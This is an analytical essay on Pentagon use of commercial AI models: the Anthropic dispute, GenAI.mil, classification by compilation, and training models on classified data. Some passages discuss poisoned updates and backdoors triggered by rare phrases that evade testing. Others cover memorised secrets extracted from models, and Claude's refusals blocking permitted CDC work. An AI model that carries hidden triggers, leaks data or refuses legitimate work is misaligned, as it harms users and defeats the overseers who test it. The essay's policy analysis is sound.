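One episode suggests how Anthropic might learn about military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in a US operation, the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic itself submitted these reports to the court and suggested that the affair was a misunderstanding. The government's evidence did not make clear whether the executive who raised the matter was concerned about the model's abilities,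 the operation's legality or something else, and Lin's order mentions no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection.

If the reports are right, Anthropic had to ask another company how its own model was being used. Michael then gave the questioning as one of his reasons for regarding Anthropic as hostile. A supplier that can't see the network has few ways to check on its customer except by asking, and any supplier that reads Michael's memo will hesitate to ask.

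### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The best-documented case of Claude's refusals causing trouble in government is still at the CDC, a civilian health agency. Lin attributed the trouble to the agency's use of the general model instead of a specially tailored Claude Gov.

She did not list the refused prompts. They were most likely about pathogens, because Anthropic trains Claude not to help with biological weapons. A laboratory's question about how a virus spreads between hosts can look much like a question from someone planning to spread it. The general model cannot reliably confirm that a user works in a government laboratory, so Anthropic has to set the limit for users it cannot identify.

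Ramasamy testified that Anthropic worked "promptly" on the problem once it knew, though that is the company's own description and the repair took some time. In an email exchange between Amodei and Michael that began in December 2025, the issue was described as "now almost resolved". The eventual remedy, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, was access to a version with fewer guardrails. A public health agency may be able to wait for such a fix outside an epidemic, but a military unit with an operation under way could not, which is one reason to tune a model before delivery.

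The CDC is a civilian agency, but it needed something closer to a government variant. Anthropic had described the Claude Gov models as built "exclusively" for national security customers, but in August 2025 the company and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver them to all three branches of government, so staff in Congress and the courts might use them too. Commercial tools are also used in military work. During the litigation, the department's lawyers accepted that a contractor could write software for the department with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool.

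A single government variant is a blunt way to deal with this variety. The CDC needs frank answers about pathogens but little help with offensive cyber operations, while an intelligence agency may need the reverse. Limits matched to each agency's task would suit both better, but every extra version needs its own tuning and testing, and someone has to decide which users may use which version.

The two courts interpreted such incidents differently. Lin saw a mismatch between the product and the government's needs that the parties had resolved. The D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and counted this as support for the Pentagon's view that the company was a risk. The appeals court had a point, since the refusals did happen. But the CDC case involved limits on a product for the general public,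 so it is weak evidence about a variant that Anthropic had built to refuse less.

### Backdoors, "drift" and poisoned updates

Michael set out the department's fears in a four-page memorandum on 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared "drift", meaning that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He warned that the department would depend on a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways of controlling it).

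During the litigation, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude remotely. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the rest of the government's file explained how Anthropic could reach a model on a classified network, and the government did not answer the company's evidence that it could not. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

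Drift, at least as Michael described it, is a misunderstanding, because a deployed model's weights do not change and new data cannot degrade them. The same model can answer the same question differently because text generation involves chance, but that is true from the first day. A fixed model does become outdated. If its training ended in 2025, it will have no information about a missile that appeared in 2026 unless someone gives it a document. The supplier can fix this by providing a newer model, but by the end of the case the government said it feared a newer model.

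By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, one secretly trained to fail or misbehave. Lin's order lists several reasons to doubt this. The department tests each version on the kinds of task it has planned and decides when to install it. The government did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic software had found anything wrong. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the company's supposed untrustworthiness as the only difference between Anthropic and its rivals.

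This answers the accusation against one company well, but it is less reassuring about the technology. Lin found only that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a poisoned model, not that they would catch one. Any evaluation covers a small sample of the prompts a model will receive in use. If a model had been trained to misbehave only when given a particular rare phrase, testers who never typed that phrase would see nothing odd. Khlaaf and her colleagues had raised a similar worry about outsiders who plant text on the web. The department's other AI suppliers could hide a flaw in the same way.

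### Behaviour that arrives with the weights

A weaker version of the government's concern is more plausible and doesn't assume sabotage. A provider decides during training what its model will tend to do and decline to do, and those tendencies are part of the weights installed on the classified network.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the May 2026 argument before the D.C. Circuit, the government's side raised the possibility of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, disputed this, saying the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That addresses changes after delivery, but not a tendency already in the model when it arrived, which Anthropic would never need to alter.

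The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, under a different, broader statute than the one before Lin, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military could keep an approved model for years, but it wants current ones, and its own 30-day rule means accepting new weights often.

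More disclosure would help, but only up to a point. Anthropic could give the department a list of the tasks it has deliberately blocked in Claude Gov, and testers could check it. But it could not fully list how a model trained on broad principles will respond to every request. Lin noted that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, so Anthropic may also be unaware of some of the restrictions that the government doesn't know about.

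The same property can also benefit the public. Of the three layers, only training can still stop a prohibited use as it happens, because live monitoring cannot operate on a classified network and the contract cannot enforce itself. If training leads Claude Gov to hesitate over compiling files on law-abiding citizens, it will do so without a connection to Anthropic or anyone's permission. A general who needs a dependable tool will see that as a defect, while a citizen worried about surveillance may see it as the last safeguard left. It is an unreliable safeguard, since users can reword a request until the model complies, and the department is free to prefer a model that always complies.

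### The price of isolation

The department has sound reasons for keeping Anthropic out. Prompts can reveal as much as documents do. Someone who read a month of one command's questions would learn which country it was studying, which ships it was following and what it did not know. Foreign spies would have a strong motive to break into Anthropic if the company held such a record, and an equally strong one if it could shut the model off. The arrangement disclosed in court protects the military from the interference that Michael's memorandum described.

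It also removes the provider's best means of noticing problems, including the model's errors as well as deliberate misuse. A company that can observe a model in use may find out that it misreads tables or invents sources. With Claude Gov, Anthropic depends on what customers choose to report. Ramasamy testified that, apart from the dispute over limits, the company had "only ever received positive feedback" on Claude's performance from government users. The model may have performed well, but one would also expect such feedback if analysts had missed some of its mistakes or could not describe them to a supplier without revealing the secret task.

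Flaws also take longer to fix on a classified network. If Anthropic discovers that a type of prompt gets around the general model's safeguards, it can adjust the monitoring on its own systems, but the flawed copy on the classified network stays in use until a new version has passed its tests.

Secrecy explains why risk scores and prompts must stay on the classified network, but not why only the department's own people can read them. Anthropic already had employees with clearances, and a few of them could in principle review the highest-scoring prompts inside the secure building and carry nothing out. The department would object, because even a cleared employee needs a reason to know about a particular operation, and because it had already treated one question from an Anthropic executive as a threat. It would more easily accept an inspector general (a government watchdog who works inside an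 agency), and perhaps a neutral auditor like the one in Turner's draft rules for Google. Either could check the record without giving Anthropic a say in operations. The arrangement Lin described doesn't provide for any such reviewer, so the department itself decides whether anyone checks how it uses Claude Gov.

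## GenAI.mil: commercial chatbots for everyday military work

Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, including analysts on classified networks. Most military work is unclassified paperwork, and on 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for that work. Many staff found out from a pop-up on their work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) said colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their machines. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon confirmed that the portal was real. Hegseth wanted AI in everyone's "battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, 2025).

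The portal opened with one tool, Google's Gemini for Government. Military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, the model run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, followed on 31 August 2026. The department had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Who uses it

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. More than 1.6 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had tried GenAI.mil by June 2026, and more than 1.7 million had by the end of August. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol repeated the 1.7 million figure on 22 September and estimated that half a million of those people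 used it almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to another senior official. Mazol's lower figure may have been the August count.

The totals are a poor measure of how much people rely on the portal. The Department of War (2026) reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million would average fewer than 60 prompts for each of the 1.6 million users, so a large share of them probably tried it a few times and stopped using it.

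Early users wrote emails, award recommendations and performance reviews. An infantry corporal drafted standard operating procedures for his company and said the model covered things he had not thought of. A reservist had it produce 60-day training plans, which were fine except that they lacked military terminology.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told reporters that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). This describes their intent, but OpenAI also wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the models support "all lawful uses". When Gemini launched, Google Cloud (2025) listed risk assessments for operational planning among the tasks it could help with. Although writing these assessments is paperwork, commanders may act on them.

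### How the military versions differ

Users need a common access card (the military's smart identity card) and a computer on the unclassified network to log in. All three tools may hold controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, and a green banner reminds users what they can and can't share. Mazol said the department will also put commercial models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and in special access programs.

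The military version of Gemini seems to differ from the commercial product mainly in where it runs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised military staff "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". Google describes the hosting as a "software-defined" sovereign cloud, so much of the separation depends on software. DISA's guide is inconsistent about whether software separation is enough at level 5.

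OpenAI calls ChatGPT Mil a custom version, and a defence official told Nextgov that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model. Neither has made clear whether ChatGPT Mil's weights differ from the public version's, or only the machines and settings around them. It launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (copies of the chatbot that a user sets up for a recurring task), and the department will add other features over time.

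Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June OpenAI still expected to launch it in early July. A former defence official called this kind of preparation "arduous". DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape. The process took over six months, so the department's 30-day target for new models looks optimistic.

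Gemini on GenAI.mil draws on web content by default, so civilian material still comes in. The department advertised the feature as a way to "dramatically" reduce false answers, but a defence official told DefenseScoop it was "catastrophic for accuracy". Whether it helps depends on the question. Web sources are useful for finding the population of a port city, but a mechanic who needs the current maintenance procedure should get it only from the manual. Users can switch the feature off, though the official complained that nobody had told them to look for the setting.

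### What happens to the prompts

Google promised at launch that it would never use the Department of War's data to train its "public models". OpenAI made a similar promise about its "public or commercial models" and added that the data stays in the government environment. The department did not mention prompt storage or training when it announced Grok, but DISA's rule against using the department's data outside the contract should also apply to Grok.

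These promises are good but narrower than they sound. Read literally, neither stops a company from training a government variant on military prompts if the department agrees, and the department already plans to train models on classified data. Google Cloud gives a broader guarantee for the product in general, saying it does not train its foundational models on customer data.

A promise not to train on prompts also doesn't rule out storing them. In December 2025 several service members asked where their queries went and who could see them, and the department did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions. Soldiers should probably assume that their prompts are stored. The U.S. Army (2025) issued guidance in August telling those in charge of its AI systems to manage prompts and AI-generated content as records, partly because freedom-of-information law may apply to them.

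Public chatbots carry more risk. *Large Language Models*, guidance from the Air Force's lawyers, the JAG Corps, warns that a company may share what users type or later change its terms. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that stores data in China. Soon after DeepSeek launched in the United States, researchers found a security gap that had exposed more than a million records, including users' inputs.

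### How unclassified documents add up to a secret

GenAI.mil's security depends on people being able to tell what is unclassified. Markings usually show whether a single document is unclassified, but they may not show whether a set of documents is.

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a combination of individually unclassified items, which is known as classification by compilation. Together, the items must reveal an association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that none of them reveals alone. The combination becomes classified only if an official with the authority to classify decides that it should be.

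Take three invented documents from the same week in March.

| Document | Contents | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel order | 800 tonnes of marine fuel for a chartered cargo ship in California, due on 14 March | A ship needs fuel |
| Duty roster | 400 soldiers of an engineer battalion unavailable for 90 days from 12 March | An exercise, or a training course |
| Port booking | A berth for the same ship from 14 to 16 March, with parking for 120 vehicles from the battalion's base | Somebody is moving equipment |

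Together they show that the battalion's vehicles will leave California by sea on about 16 March and that its soldiers will be away for three months. If the ship burns 40 tonnes a day at 15 knots, the fuel ordered will last 20 days and take it about 7,200 nautical miles, which is enough to reach Japan or the Philippines but not to return. Since the soldiers are engineers, they are probably being sent to build something. An adversary could use all of this, though each of the three clerks wrote down only part of it.

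Three offices would normally hold these documents, and anyone who wanted to combine them would need access to all three and a reason to do it. With a chatbot, a logistics officer can upload them to one project and ask for a timeline as part of her normal work. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians use ChatGPT Mil for "reconciling supply and maintenance updates, drafting transportation requirements", which is very close to this task. The answer might give the unit, the date and the likely destination in one paragraph, on a network that is not authorized to hold classified information.

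A filter that scans uploads for the word "Secret" would find nothing, because the sensitive fact first appears in the answer. A model could check its own answers for such combinations, but it would need a list of the associations the military considers secret, and that list is itself sensitive. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, concluded that judging compilations takes so many linked decisions that a human will always have to be involved. On GenAI.mil, the first person to see the answer is usually the user, who may have no authority to classify anything and may not realise that a decision is needed.

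Persistent projects make this worse. Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks" meant to capture what an organisation knows, so a project that starts out harmless may no longer be harmless after nine months of additions.

### Cleaning up a spill

Security officers call it a spill when information ends up on a system that isn't approved for it. Usually, the user reports it and leaves the material alone. Technicians then isolate the affected accounts and machines, trace the copies and erase them, while an investigator works out who saw the material and how much damage that could do.

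Classified material entered into a chatbot can be harder to trace than material sent by email, because it may be in the prompt, the uploaded file, the answer, a saved project, an agent built from it, and the logs and backups. Erasing all of it is also hard to reconcile with the Army's instruction to keep prompts as records. If the provider keeps its promise not to train on users' data, the material won't be in the model's weights. But the law firm Tully Rinckey warns that a user who only paraphrases classified tactics in GenAI.mil may still have made an unauthorised disclosure.

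Some parts of the military don't want their files uploaded even to approved tools. In 2026 the military's bomb-disposal technology centre told technicians not to upload restricted manuals to any generative AI system, including GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data*. The manuals explain how to take apart American and foreign weapons. Brian Castner, a former bomb-disposal officer, pointed out that other countries would like to know which of their weapons the Americans can disarm. Internal correspondence suggested that users "may be attempting" uploads, but a Navy spokesman said there were no known incidents. The same community is looking for ways to use AI on this material, so it seems to object to uncontrolled use more than to the technology.

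The government has to ask the company to do most of the clean-up on a public chatbot. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news site for people with security clearances, quotes an expert who warns that nobody can fully verify what the service has retained or reused.

The best-documented case comes from a civilian agency. In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends federal networks, reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public ChatGPT. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the uploads set off internal security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department. The agency said Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use. Senator Grassley (2026) then asked him for a list of the documents and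 the review's findings, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

The alerts worked, but they came after the upload and couldn't undo it. Gottumukkala had sought access to the public chatbot even though the department had its own, DHSChat.

### Better tools at home

Several people told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that military personnel had already been using public chatbots for routine paperwork, and one official worried about what had ended up in commercial models. Before GenAI.mil, the services had tried both bans and tools of their own. Roulette (2023), in *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, reports that on 29 September 2023, two years before the portal existed, the Space Force barred its staff from using web-based generative AI on government computers without approval. It cited "data aggregation risks", a concern about compilation.

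Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, objected that people would turn to personal devices and accounts, where nobody could monitor their use. Chaillan had a stake in this because he had founded Ask Sage, a rival product that about 500 Space Force staff were using, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. His objection is still reasonable, since a ban that covers government computers doesn't cover personal phones.

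An approved portal should reduce the temptation to use personal chatbot accounts for work, and for many people it probably has, but it hasn't removed it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said in September 2026 that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was paying for Claude while the department was removing it from its own networks.

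This is one person's estimate, and the official did not describe putting government material into Claude. The official complained mainly that GenAI.mil had no interface through which other programs could call it and that it couldn't work inside the official's inbox. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, which is odd, because the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal by June. Perhaps the official meant agents that can act in other systems, or didn't know about the feature.

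The missing connections are partly a security measure. An assistant that can read an inbox can combine everything in it, so the features that would keep staff from using their personal accounts would also make compilation easier. No setting avoids both problems. Based on the bans, I expect that a slow official tool leads some people to use a fast private one, where the department has no logs.

### Letting AI manage classification

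On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum ordering a pilot that uses AI on the classification system (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Within six months, the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which are the first rulings that a piece of information is secret.

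That phrase could describe either a well-organised database of decisions that people make or a system that makes the decisions itself. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the underlying models or the risks.

The case for change is strong. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and an August notice to industry blamed their outdated tools for high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Reading them once, at one minute a page, would take more than 1,100 working years. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a problem. It can keep information from allies who need it in a joint operation. Wallin thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to do much harm.

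Wallin worried that an automated system could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that some would go out to partners with weaker security before anyone noticed. Faster declassification would also give an adversary more pieces of information to combine. Having people check every decision would catch some of these errors, but it would bring back the delay the pilot is supposed to remove, so reviewers would probably check only a sample.

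AI might be better than people at spotting dangerous compilations, because it can compare a new document with thousands that the department has already released, more than any human reviewer could remember. But to do this well, ACME would need access to both the released documents and the secrets they might reveal, which would make it a very valuable target. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. A short trial can measure how often ACME agrees with human classifiers on single documents, but the damage from a dangerous compilation may not show until an adversary has combined the information.

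## The plan to train models on classified data

The providers on GenAI.mil promise not to train their public models on what soldiers type, but the Pentagon wants companies to do some training on classified files. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the department was discussing secure sites where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents while answering a question, and the military had used some of them to analyse targets in Iran. Under the plan, models would also learn from the documents, so their weights would retain some information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

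### What the Pentagon has in mind

The training would happen in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a summary of the original report. Each site would pair a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department would first test how well the models perform with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The contracts would have to settle separately who owns the weights trained on the classified data.

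The plan reverses earlier practice. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft kept GPT-4 static when it put the model on its air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, so the model could read files but not learn from them. Earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

Training is attractive because it could teach a model the abbreviations, report formats and recurring patterns in hundreds of thousands of files, whereas a model that only reads documents gets a few at a time. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She added that if an agency feeds it too little, it can't do its job.

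The department has not announced that any company has started training models on classified data. A Pentagon official told German in April that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but would not discuss the timing or the software design. The agreements of 1 May put companies' AI on classified networks, but running a model on those networks is a much smaller step than training it there.

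Emil Michael told reporters including Vincent that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September. Having several suppliers makes sense for buying software, but it multiplies the risk from training. If the department trained three suppliers' models on the same files and did the same with a new version every quarter, after a year it would have twelve sets of weights with traces of the same secrets.

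A Senate bill, S. 4656 (published on GovInfo), defines "covered contract" to include agreements to train or fine-tune AI models for the department. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's main AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, now lists only its top two officials on its website. If the office took on classified training, the public might not learn who was in charge of it.

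### One question through a retrieval system

The alternative to training is retrieval. Its main advantage is that the system can check a user's access rights for every document. For example, German's Iraq analyst might ask her assistant how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf.

Most of the preparation happens before she asks. Software splits each report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and copies the report's markings onto every passage, including its classification level, its compartments and any limits on sharing it with allies. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the passages, markings and numbers in a vector database.

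When the analyst types her question, the system identifies her from her login and looks up her current access rights, say Secret plus one compartment on Gulf shipping. It converts her question into numbers in the same way and finds the closest passages among those she is allowed to see. It then puts the best eight or so in front of her question and sends the whole text to a commercial model on a secure server. The model writes an answer from those passages without any change to its weights, ideally naming the reports so that she can check them.

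The system has to check what the analyst may see before the model reads anything. If the model first read every relevant passage and a filter then inspected its answer, the filter would have to recognise a secret in any paraphrase. When the check comes first, passages the analyst may not see never reach the model, so she cannot extract them however she words her question. *Permit* (2026) also distinguishes controlling what a model generates, which is the paper's subject, from filtering documents outside the model, as retrieval systems do.

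Agencies can keep separate libraries, as German describes, or keep one large library and check access to each document. Separate libraries are more secure because a software fault in one can't expose another, but a report that five groups need has to be copied into five libraries. A single library avoids the copies and allows finer distinctions, but it puts everything in one database and relies on one piece of software never making a mistake.

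Both depend on correct markings, and according to the October memorandum that Lawrence reviewed, there are "incorrect classifications". A retrieval system will give a wrongly marked report to someone who shouldn't see it. But once somebody corrects the marking, the next search uses the new one, and an analyst who loses her access immediately loses the ability to retrieve the files. Retrieval doesn't solve classification by compilation, though.

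### Why the weights take the highest label

Training removes the point at which the system could check anyone's rights. At each step, the training software takes a batch of passages, calculates for every weight how a small change would improve the model's predictions of those passages, and then moves all the weights a little:

new weights = old weights − step size × average of the passages' gradients

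A gradient lists those calculated effects, one for each weight. A report on Gulf shipping and a report on Chinese missiles in the same batch both change the same weights, and the next batch changes them again. After a million steps, the file has no separate part for the missile report that software could withhold from the shipping analyst. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes restricted knowledge as entangled with a model's general abilities, which makes a clean separation inside one model impractical. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who sells retrieval software to the government and so has an interest in the answer, told German that with such a model "compartmentalization goes out the window".

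Computer security has had a formal way to describe this problem since the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, wrote down rules for computers that hold files at several levels of secrecy. Every user, program and file gets a label made of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. There are two main rules:

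- A user or program may read a file only if its own label dominates the file's. This is usually shortened to "no read up".
- It may write to a file only if the file's label dominates its own ("no write down"). Otherwise a program could read a Top Secret report and copy it into an unclassified one.

For example, a training run might read Secret reports in an invented compartment called HARBOUR, Top Secret reports in another called LANTERN, and Confidential reports in no compartment. Under the rules, the training program needs a label of at least Top Secret with both compartments to read all three. The program writes the weights to a file, so that file needs at least the same label. Anyone who queries the model is reading from that file, so they need Top Secret clearance and access to both compartments. An analyst with Secret clearance and access only to HARBOUR can't use the model, even to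 ask about a HARBOUR report she already has.

Weights trained on mixed data are generally assigned the highest classification level in the data and every compartment in it. The rules also forbid ever returning the weights to the provider's commercial product, even though most of what the model learned came from the public web.

This is arguably too strict. A person with Top Secret clearance writes Secret and unclassified memos every day, and the department trusts her to leave out more highly classified material. Bell and LaPadula allowed for this with "trusted" programs, which may write to lower classification levels because somebody has shown that they won't misuse the exemption. A model could qualify in principle. Whether one does in practice depends on how reliably it avoids revealing classified information it has learned, and the evidence on memorisation is discouraging.

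### A model for every combination of compartments

If no single model can serve everyone, the department could train several. *DOMBA* (2024), a paper on access control for language models, describes a separate model for each access level as the basic approach. This works if users fall into a few groups that share little, but it works badly for compartments, because people have access to various combinations of them.

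With ten compartments, users could have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of access, including access to none. Each compartment appears in half of these combinations, so if each combination had its own model, a single mislabelled report could require retraining 512 models. The real number would be smaller because many combinations have no users, but every model in use would still need its own tests, and the department wants new versions within 30 days of release.

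Training one model on all ten compartments avoids that work, but few people would be allowed to use the model. If half of the analysts had access to each compartment, independently of the others, only about 10 out of 10,000 would have access to all ten.

Researchers have therefore tried to put each compartment's knowledge into a small add-on called an adapter. The provider freezes the general model's weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. In the most common method, LoRA, the adjustment to a block of weights W is the product of two thin blocks, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If the thin blocks are 16 numbers wide, the adapter needs about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. Ten compartments need ten adapters, and the system loads only the ones that match a user's access rights. *Role-Aware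 Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes an earlier design, AdapterSwap, which has an adapter for each access level and combines them when a user asks a question.

This improves on a single mixed model. An adapter that the system hasn't loaded can't reveal anything, provided that the base model and any shared adapter contain only what every user may see.

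Combining adapters is the difficult part. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for subjects such as art, geography and history on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then merged the ones a user was entitled to. They compared ordinary averaging with a more elaborate method meant to stop the adapters from interfering with each other, and found no consistent difference. With two or three adapters merged, the Llama model scored about 0.5 per cent on a set of factual questions and the Mistral model about 1.2 per cent.

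Those scores are so low that the experiment is little guide to how well adapters would hold military knowledge. The paper's figures for single adapters don't help much either, because the gain reported in its introduction is about ten times the gain in its results table. The security finding is more useful. A statistical test could distinguish text on a loaded subject from other text with a score of 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their method does not provide strict isolation. For the military, the score matters mostly where the existence of a compartment is itself secret.

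A report that draws on two compartments, such as HARBOUR and LANTERN, can't go into either one's adapter because only people with access to both may read it. Permissioned LLMs, another design that *Role-Aware Language Models* describes, gives a separate adapter to each group of records that need identical credentials. If the files used every possible combination of ten compartments, this would again require more than 1,000 adapters. *Permit* also notes that the overhead of separate modules grows with the number of roles, levels and domains. The approach could work for an agency with a handful of large compartments and few overlapping reports, but probably not for one with hundreds of small programmes.

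Other researchers keep everything in one model and try to make it enforce each user's permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about whether the user has the right to an answer before giving one. The model refused more unauthorised requests while remaining accurate on its tasks, and it resisted attacks generated by people, other models and automated search. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* steers the model's internal calculations towards what the user may see, without further training.

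These methods could be valuable as a second barrier, but the secrets remain in the weights, so the highest label still applies. Like refusals, the methods also fail some of the time. If users ask 20,000 questions a day that touch on files they aren't cleared for, and the model wrongly answers one in 10,000, it leaks two secrets a day.

### How much a model keeps

The published weights of a large model are far smaller than its training text, and the model doesn't keep a copy of every document. It still has room for short facts, such as the name of an agent or the location of a radar. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training hundreds of them, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored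 about 3.6 bits per weight. A twenty-letter name takes at most 160 bits as ordinary computer text, so about 45 weights have enough capacity to store it.

When the researchers switched to real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they relied increasingly on general patterns and kept less about each passage. This helps protect an average web page among trillions of words. But a set of classified reports for fine-tuning would be far smaller, and an intelligence agency has to worry more about its most exposed secret than its average one.

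Models memorise some books much more than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) calculated how likely each of 13 models was to continue passages from books word for word. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, had a better-than-even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) for passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. Text from that novel is repeated across the web in copies, extracts and quotations. A source's report is similarly repeated when analysts quote it in one daily briefing after another.

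Refusals don't reliably stop models from revealing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial products and recovered about 96 per cent of one novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The spread suggests that a provider's choices greatly affect how much text can be extracted, though results for one famous book can't show how these products would handle a report that appeared only once in their training data.

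In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of text, into which they had inserted passages, invented biographies and other material a chosen number of times. The risk of memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so models were less likely to memorise a password from the larger set when it appeared the same number of times in both. Mixing secrets into a large amount of harmless text should therefore reduce the risk, but a provider that fine-tunes a model on a compartment's files makes secrets a larger share of the training text.

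All of these tests understate the danger because they mostly look for matching words, and a paraphrase would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service. They also overstate it, because researchers who already have a book can check whether the model got it right, while someone looking for an unknown secret has to tell a memorised name from an invented one.

### Differential privacy and the repeated secret

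There is a way to train a model so that no single document can influence it much, with a mathematical guarantee. It is called differential privacy. Let D be a set of training documents and D′ the same set without one of them. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

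and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, including the document can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the document has practically no effect. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4.

To achieve this, the training software limits how much any one passage can change the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide the change that remains. The noise also obscures useful information the model would otherwise learn. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a model trained this way, explains that the noise makes training less stable as well.

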